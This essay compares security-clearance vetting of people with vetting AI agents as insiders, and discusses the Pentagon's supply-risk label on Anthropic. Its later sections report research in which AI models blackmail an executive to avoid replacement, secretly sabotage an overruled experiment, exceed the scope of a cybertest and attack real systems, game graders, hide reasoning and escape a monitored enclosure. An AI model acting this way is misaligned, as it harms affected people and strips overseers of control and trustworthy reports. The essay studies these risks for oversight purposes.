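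In the same calculation, the argument weakens at a lower threshold, which would stop six more spies but exclude 156,000 more loyal people. Each additional spy would cost about $2.6 billion to stop. The dollar amounts are invented, but the pattern would hold for other prices. Defenders of the rule on doubt tend to consider one case at a time, and a single refusal costs little, but tens of thousands of them cost a lot. The National Research Council noted that an agency would have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or pay to investigate them all, to improve its chance of catching one threat. Refusing someone also reduces risk by less than it seems to, because the replacement carries some risk too.

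Adjudicators refuse so few people that the system is much closer to having a high threshold for refusal than a low one, so most would-be spies with clean records will pass. Defenders who justify vetting by misconduct rather than spying make a claim that agencies can test, because there are enough cases of misconduct to count. The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program removed 1,900 people in 1990 alone, more than ten times the number of known spies from 1947 to 2015 who held clearances when they began spying.

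## Which parts of personnel security are being applied to AI systems

Limits on access, a second approver and monitoring can reduce harm without anyone predicting who will betray a trust, so in principle they can restrain software as well as people. Agencies have begun to need such restraints on AI. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's service for using commercial AI models, has more than 1.3 million users. They can use it to build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision, and the department lets those agents work with its most sensitive unclassified data. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models also run on the department's classified networks. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would be part of analysts' software within a couple of years and would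 help draft key judgments.

An AI agent with this kind of access resembles an insider. The government's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it doesn't depend on motive. But Pistillo and colleagues found that most of the rules refer to "a person", and that the rules for contractors define an insider as "personnel". An agency could follow its insider-threat program fully without ever checking what its AI agents do.

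The Defense Department has to authorize any software before it runs on its networks, so AI systems there get some vetting. That process mainly tests whether a system is secure against attack, while insider-threat programs look for trusted users who misuse access they are supposed to have.

### Three proposals

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, start from the practice of vetting people. Paul Martin used to run the British government's center for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They then sort protective measures into three groups:

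| Group | For people | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before trust | Identity, criminal and employment checks | Tests of honesty and ability; the model card, a document in which a developer describes its model |
| During trust | Monitoring, and ways for colleagues to report concerns | Software that detects unusual behavior; models from different companies that check one another |
| Across the whole system | Governance and workplace culture | Governance and workplace culture |

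Martin and Mercer compare a model card to a job applicant's CV, and the country where a company developed a model to nationality. They also imagine a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, keeping a record of models' wrongdoing, much like a criminal record. But they say none of the usual checks on applicants carry over directly to AI. They think integrity, competence and consistency carry over fairly well, while "benign intentions" do not. They also concede that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, so a method borrowed from the field isn't already proven.

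Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, wrote a memorandum to the US government in June 2026. They argue that AI models now combine privileged access with the ability to act against their organization's wishes, which makes the risk they pose "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. They want agencies to test each model in the circumstances where it will work, since a model that behaves well as an office assistant may not with access to a weapons database. They also want agencies to define in advance the behaviors that would disqualify a model, monitor it throughout its use, and have procedures for containing it, withdrawing its access and formally reviewing any incident.

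They accept that misbehavior in a test designed to provoke it doesn't show that a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Their phrase "functionally indistinguishable" is also too strong. The harm may look the same, but an agency has different evidence about a model than about an employee and can do different things to it. They cite the thirteen adjudicative guidelines as a precedent without saying which would apply to models. Those on debt, foreign relatives and alcohol have no obvious counterpart.

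In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, is less worried about stolen files than about influence. Her example is Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union while running his service's work against Soviet spies. Philby could tell Moscow what British and American officials knew, and he could also shape what they believed about the Soviets. An AI agent that summarizes reports has a similar influence, because it decides what analysts see first and what they never see.

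Graves proposes that each agency employ AI counterintelligence officers who work for the agency rather than the model's supplier. They would check which data each AI agent had used, which intelligence products it had helped write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. They would repeat the review when the training, the threat or the mission changed. If an agent turned out to be unreliable, they would also work out which past judgments to reopen, because fixing the model would not correct intelligence estimates that had already reached the president.

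Graves limits the proposal to systems with trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believes. She treats invented facts as an accuracy problem and the hacking of a model as a cybersecurity problem. The comparison with spies doesn't extend to motive, since models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. She thinks agencies are better placed with AI than with people in one respect, because they can pause a model, copy it and examine its internal activity.

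The hardest part of this job would be noticing a slanted summary, because each sentence in it may be true. Access logs would show which reports the agent opened but not whether it gave them the right weight. An agency could have analysts write some assessments from the same reporting without the agent's help and compare the results, though that would take some of the time the agent was meant to save.

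### Part by part

Most personnel security measures that limit what people can do have a usable counterpart for AI agents, but those that depend on predicting behavior are harder to apply.

| Part | Counterpart for an AI agent | Who uses it | Does it require judging motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels and compartments | Limits on the networks and data an agent can reach | The Defense Department, which grades its cloud systems by sensitivity | No |
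| Need-to-know | Permission for only the files and tools a task requires | Software developers | No, but someone has to judge the task |
| Second approver | A person or another model approves an action first | Programmers whose coding agents ask before running a command | No |
| Interim access | Limited use while testing continues | AI companies that release a model to selected customers first | Partly |
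| Continuous vetting | Activity logs and repeated testing | Agencies log people's activity on classified networks; Graves and Pistillo and colleagues propose equivalents for agents | Not for logs; partly for tests |
| Revocation | Withdrawing an agent's permissions or removing the model | The Defense Department, for Anthropic's models | No |

**Levels and compartments.** Bell and LaPadula's rule works unchanged for an agent, since it only compares labels. Training raises a new problem because a model trained on Top Secret documents may reproduce them when someone asks the right question, while an analyst can leave Top Secret facts out of a Secret memo. The model's own label therefore has to dominate the label of everything in its training data. This already matters. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that companies had used Defense Department data to adjust a model. Agencies can keep a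 separate copy of a model for each compartment, whereas an analyst admitted to two compartments can't forget one while working in the other.

**Need-to-know.** An agent that works through its user's account can open whatever the user can, and much faster. Chelsea Manning's leaks showed that need-to-know gives little protection when it relies on users' restraint, and an agent told to find everything relevant to a question has no reason to limit its search. Martin and Mercer warn of "privilege creep", in which employees keep old permissions as they change jobs, and suggest that an AI might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming it couldn't finish its work otherwise. An agency could reduce this risk by giving the agent permissions that expire with each task. This would be too much trouble for most employees, but software can issue and cancel permissions in seconds.

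**A second approver.** Many coding agents ask their user before they delete a file or run a command. After enough harmless requests, people tend to approve the next one without reading it, as a system administrator's partner may do under the two-person rule. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different companies check each other, which would avoid the fatigue but not correlated mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. An agency could measure this correlation, unlike the one between human partners, by giving two models the same thousand cases and counting how often both fail.

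An interim clearance is based largely on what applicants write about themselves. An agency that relies on the model card when it starts using a model is in a similar position, because the developer wrote the card. Until the agency finishes its own tests, its main safeguard is limiting what the model can access. The more access it grants before then, the more it relies on a prediction of how the model will behave.

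The record checks in continuous vetting don't apply to a model, which has no arrests, debts or foreign travel. User activity monitoring transfers well, provided that each agent has its own account. Otherwise the logs will attribute the agent's actions to the person whose account it uses. The timing of reviews also has to change, because employees usually change gradually but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may bring new risks if nobody examines it as closely as the original. A new version is therefore more like a new employee than an existing one due for reinvestigation.

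**Revocation.** Copies of a model are nearly identical, so serious misconduct by one is evidence against all of them, whereas misconduct by one human analyst usually reveals little about the others. Removing every copy at once could stop much of an agency's work, which gives managers the same reason to hesitate that commanders had when they were short of certified guards. The risk of such hesitation is the best argument for Pistillo and colleagues' demand that agencies define disqualifying behavior beforehand.

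Clearance adjudication has no settled equivalent for AI systems. An adjudicator would have to judge from a model's record how it is likely to behave when nobody is checking, but a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it.

### The people who can copy a model

AI companies also face the older problem of deciding which people to trust. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that companies keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access and set up insider-threat programs.

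Some companies have adopted a version of the two-person rule. OpenAI said in 2024 that employees needed approval from more than one person to access sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights as one of the security measures it introduced in May 2025. These rules require a second person to approve access, but not necessarily to watch what happens next, as a partner in a nuclear no-lone zone must. Anthropic's security standard at the time was also not meant to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

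Model weights are in one way easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are too large to memorize or photograph. A company can therefore limit how much data leaves its systems and notice a long transfer. Anthropic has said that it introduced such limits. These limits don't protect the methods that researchers know, and OpenAI has used something like compartments for those. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI employees had to check that a colleague had been admitted to a secret project before discussing it in shared office space.

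AI companies vet their staff, but with fewer powers than the government. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. A private employer can't search intelligence files. American law also generally forbids it to reject people for their national origin, while a clearance adjudicator may count close relatives living under a hostile government against an applicant. A company that copied the clearance guidelines on foreign influence could exclude many loyal researchers, because a large share of the field's talent was born abroad.

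The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, suggests that checks on behavior at work matter more. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. According to prosecutors, he copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so the badge system recorded him as present.

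### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Defense Department has also had to decide whether to trust an AI supplier. Anthropic's contract terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the later court opinion. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused the day before. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to MeriTalk, the label also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

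Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one law and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's record "slim". On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

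The government's argument was about reliability. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's restrictions and weights. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Writing for a conservative policy institute, Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the department shouldn't have to accept.

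Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their rights. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer also argued the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. Anthropic says the supply-risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

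The judges disagreed about motive. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company could be a risk without a kill switch, because it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department would need the new versions. Katsas also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI safety.

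Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Based on the words around "manipulate", she thought Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, raises the same concern.

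The majority's reasoning resembles clearance law, under which officials can refuse someone without finding bad intentions. It also resembles the Air Force's reasoning when it removed Harold Hering, who was honest but might have hesitated to launch. But the clearance system rewards candor, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions in its contract. If suppliers learn that stating a limit can get them excluded, some will have a reason not to disclose their reservations, and the department will know less about the companies it relies on.

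The government's conduct weakened its claim that the danger was urgent. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it demanded that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, and Anthropic raised this contradiction in court. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an April Axios report that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using an Anthropic model despite the exclusion. The department could answer that software built into military systems takes time to replace safely. The majority accepted a related argument about contractors, that the secretary could make a clean break because examining each use of Claude would bring delay and uncertainty.

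On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

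## Why the evidence behind human vetting may not transfer to AI motives

A background file helps an adjudicator predict what a person will do only because of some ordinary facts about people, which the guidelines take for granted:

- A person has a long record that is costly to fake. Courts, banks, employers and neighbors build it up over decades without consulting one another, and the easiest way to look reliable for ten years is to be reliable for ten years.
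- The adjudicator shares the person's basic motives. Someone who has never sold a secret still knows what it is like to owe money, love a relative or resent a boss.
- The person has one body and one career to lose, so prison and disgrace fall on whoever did the wrong.
- People change slowly. A file from the spring still describes much the same person in the winter.

There are exceptions, such as Kendall Myers, who looked for a government job because Cuban intelligence told him to. With AI models, such exceptions are closer to the norm. A company trains a model on an enormous amount of text and then on tasks that software scores, runs many identical copies of it, and often replaces it within months. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that help show how well a model's past behavior predicts its future behavior.

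### A large file and a short life

Anthropic has searched a far larger record of its models' conduct than any investigator could collect on a person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

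Staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up no other case as serious.

No team of people could read a record that large, so the company used Claude to check Claude's own record, which is a little like having an applicant's family conduct the background investigation. The missed case also shows that even an enormous record can lack important evidence.

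The record on a new model is also short because much of what its developer knows about it comes from older models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed tendency to act against its wishes across most situations. Its grounds include experience with earlier Claude models, analysis of how the company trained the current ones, and tests of their behavior. It would be poor practice to clear a woman because her older sisters kept secrets, though two models from one company may well have more in common than two sisters do.

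### When a model recognizes a test

A spy has to behave well for years because he rarely knows who is watching. A model that can tell tests from real work would need to behave well only during the tests, and would give up nothing by doing so. Researchers therefore track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article on the results (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

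Anthropic measured something narrower, which was whether recognizing a test had shaped a model's real choices. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored the transcripts. The judge found this effect in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. It would be a serious problem for the testers if a model took more care because it recognized a test, but not if it only mentioned its suspicion and carried on as before.

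Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models facing similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect from a spy who behaves well only for the polygraph.

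Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. On this evidence, a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

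*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two may be consistent because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

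Models can also make the reverse mistake of treating reality as a test. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

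To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The crews at Minot also acted on a false belief when they skipped their checks, thinking there were no warheads on the pylon. But Mythos 5's false belief does not fully explain what it did, because it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results.

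Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that nothing in the test is real. This weakens the common defense that models that misbehave in contrived experiments were only playing along.

### The threat of losing the job

The best-known of those experiments is Anthropic's 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send email without approval. They then either announced that a newer version would replace the model or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reposted the study's highlights, models from every developer turned to malicious insider behavior in at least some cases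 when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

Graves retells one scenario in which Claude controlled the company's email and learned from the messages that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported that some models blackmailed the executive in up to 96 percent of runs and that others leaked defense blueprints.

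These rates are not estimates of how often a deployed model would blackmail someone. Anthropic emphasized, as Fortune (2025) noted, that it had designed the tests to force the models to act in certain ways, and it said that models would normally refuse harmful requests. By May 2026, according to Graves, Anthropic was reporting a rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can evidently train a model out of a well-known behavior, but that is little evidence of how the model would act in scenarios nobody has published.

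The study is relevant to the assumption that people with a career to lose will be careful. Robert Hanssen stopped spying when he knew that investigators were looking for a mole. In the study's simulated companies, the prospect of losing their posts led AI models to misbehave. People can break rules to keep a job too, as when an airman hides a drinking problem to keep his certification, but they also face the threat of prison. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable. The deterrence they discuss is aimed at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model.

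Models also act against instructions when their own survival isn't at stake. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a scenario where the model was a research agent at a fictional AI company. The agent had objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on another model. The project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages, and the experiment was about to run.

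Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. One other model hid an unauthorized action once. The remaining ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but most interfered openly in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

An adjudicator would see a large difference between the open objector and the secret saboteur, because the clearance system forgives much in people who are candid. A manager would want to know about both, because in either case an agent has overridden the person in charge. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one using only some of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the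 situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that suspecting a test had any effect.

### Models that learn to please a grader

Adjudicators understand why debt is dangerous because they understand why people need money, but the strongest influence on a model may be something no applicant has ever experienced. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer hopes the model learns to do what the developer wants, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody could tell from the model's behavior which of the two it had learned.

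Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents implying the reverse.
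3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor something that it could keep only by leaving the task unfinished.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would follow the leaders in both cases, while one that followed the grader would switch sides. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

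They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat for higher scores. On average, the unmodified model shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

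The o3 results come from unreleased research versions, so they do not show how the public model behaved. They do show why good test scores are weaker evidence about a model than good conduct is about an employee. Many employees follow rules mainly to please the boss, but they have also spent years out of any boss's sight, and a background investigation largely looks for what they did then. A model is graded throughout its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model of this kind could do well in every alignment test and then behave unpredictably where no one is scoring it, or where the grader is easy to fool.

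### Change between versions

A Top Secret investigation took an average of 82 days in the spring of 2026. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 in July, and by mid-November Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, with Mythos 5.1 in between. At that pace, an investigation of one version would have ended at about the time the next version replaced it.

Successive versions of a model can behave very differently. Lynch and colleagues tested four versions of Claude Opus in the scenario about the disputed experiment. Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Runs of 20 are too few for fine comparisons, but a drop from 13 to 2 is too large to be luck. An agency that had judged Opus 4.7 by Opus 4.6 would have greatly overestimated the risk of interference, which is safer than underestimating it.

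Change is less of a worry if developers can control it. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, reports encouraging results with older Claude models, which were tested on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents explaining the company's principles and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Graves concludes that good judgment comes from understanding reasons and not from instruction alone.

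That December Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, was more cautious, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, since the paper reports one kind of training that carried over and one that did not. But a buyer can't yet assume that a developer's training for good conduct in one setting will hold in another. Adjudicators make the corresponding assumption about people without stating it. If an applicant returned a lost wallet, they take it as a small sign that she will also lock the safe.

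### Copies as second approvers

The two-person rule depends on the second person's independent judgment. A second copy of the same model doesn't provide that, because both copies share whatever makes the model dangerous in a particular situation. Copies can still act differently, because models choose their words partly at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, hid its sabotage in 11 of 20 runs of the same scenario.

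Suppose a model behaves properly in all but one situation in 1,000, and in that situation it does the wrong thing half the time. Its overall failure rate is one in 2,000. If a second copy reviews the first, it faces the same situation and also fails half the time there, so both fail one time in 4,000. The second copy halves the risk, whereas a reviewer that had the same failure rate but failed independently would reduce it to one in 4 million.

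This example is harsher than real life in one respect. A reviewer has a different task from the agent it reviews, so a model that would misuse its own access might still object if another agent did so. That needs to be tested before anyone relies on it, because two copies of a model that both object to an experiment might well agree that someone should stop it.

A model from another company is a better reviewer if it misbehaves in different situations from the model it reviews. The scenario about the disputed experiment gives some evidence of such differences, since ten of the twelve models never hid anything, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did. But open interference was common in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so an agency that paired any two of those models could have found both trying to overrule the project leader.

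### Why AI may be easier to vet

However, researchers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, which no government could do with an employee. If a model does something forbidden in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 runs have about a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once. An adjudicator sees only what happened in an applicant's one life. Martin and Mercer point out that models are also endlessly patient, and that testers can automate the tests and run them quickly.

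Spies are hard to predict because there are too few of them to study, and numbers of this size would ease that problem. By comparison, some current tests are too small to prove much. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without a fault.

What testers learn about one copy of a model also applies to every other copy with the same instructions and tools. In human vetting, even ten thousand clean files don't guarantee that the next one will be clean. Researchers can also study how a model developed during training. Højmark and colleagues compared saved versions from one training run, which is like interviewing an applicant at 15 and again at 30 with every other influence on record. If the result is bad, the developer can change the training and try again.

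Researchers can also read some of a model's internal activity. Graves describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates part of a model's internal numerical activity into ordinary language. It suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they acknowledged in their written answers. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview cheated, and the translated activity included thoughts about how to avoid detection. Someone who read only its answer might have noticed nothing. Anthropic reported that the same model privately considered that it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

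The closest equivalent in human vetting to inspecting a model is the polygraph, but its examiner has to guess what thought lies behind a racing pulse. Graves concludes that an agency able to inspect a model has a duty to do so, and would find it hard to defend a decision not to.

Testers can also compare a model's written reasoning with its account of its work. UK AISI did this in tests where earlier work already included sabotage. In the runs where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. An investigator able to compare Aldrich Ames's reports to the CIA with his private thoughts could have caught him quickly.

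Few of the people who build these tools trust them to work alone. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already monitors its models in use with systems based on tools for translating internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and AISI calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own work.

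Written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence because models need it less. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

AISI also asked models to escape a deliberately weak simulated enclosure, using a monitor that had access to their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, tested before release with its safeguards off, refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off the monitor 45 percent of the time, or in about 16 percent of all runs. For earlier models, fewer than 15 percent of attempts succeeded. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI thinks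 monitoring remains useful. But as models improve, their overseers' advantage over clearance investigators is shrinking in some respects.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI oversight should no longer rely mainly on testing before release. It favors releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and reauthorizing them periodically. Clearance officials reached a similar conclusion about people when they replaced the five-year reinvestigation with continuous vetting.

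### Whether "motive" is the right word

Motive is useful in vetting because it lets an adjudicator predict how a person will behave in future circumstances. Someone who stole documents to pay off a debt may stop once it is paid, but someone who stole them for a cause may continue.

Martin and Mercer doubt that the word "deceit" fits language models. They argue that a model's misleading answer doesn't reveal an intent to deceive, because models lack consciousness and self-awareness in the human sense. Apparently calculated deceit may result from statistical prediction applied to an ambiguous instruction. They add that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and that the same is true of people who explain their decisions afterwards.

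Lynch and colleagues think it still matters why a model did something. A model that failed to notice it was helping a fraud needs different safeguards from one that noticed and went ahead. To tell these cases apart, they considered what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed when they altered the scenario. A detective would ask similar questions, and answering them doesn't require knowing whether the model has feelings.

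The reasons models give for their behavior are a poor guide to their motives. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes "sparks of scheming", traces of the reasoning or behavior that scheming would need, in models that offer high-minded explanations. One, GLM-5.3, wrote of its concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data", and chose to behave well so that training would not have bad effects later. If such explanations are accurate, these models' motives are closer to conscience than to greed. But Mythos 5 also gave reasons for attacking real people, and it kept attacking in situations where it had said those reasons did not hold, so they probably did not cause the attacks.

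Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how far a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. This definition describes a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do under given conditions, and leaves out the model's motive, which an investigator would care about. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid changes to itself so that it can pursue something else later. Both motives would produce the same result in the experiment, but the second would be far more dangerous once the grader was gone.

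Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model that summarizes intelligence slants its reports toward what senior officials want to hear. Reading a thousand good summaries wouldn't answer the question, because accurate reporting and flattery look the same whenever the officials are right. The agency could instead give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the officials hope to find, have both summarize the same files, and measure how much the summaries differ. It would have to plant the beliefs in a way that the model didn't take for a test. It would also need to check the result against summaries from real work, since Hsu and Arnesen found that tests and real use can differ. Each new version of the model would need the same checks.

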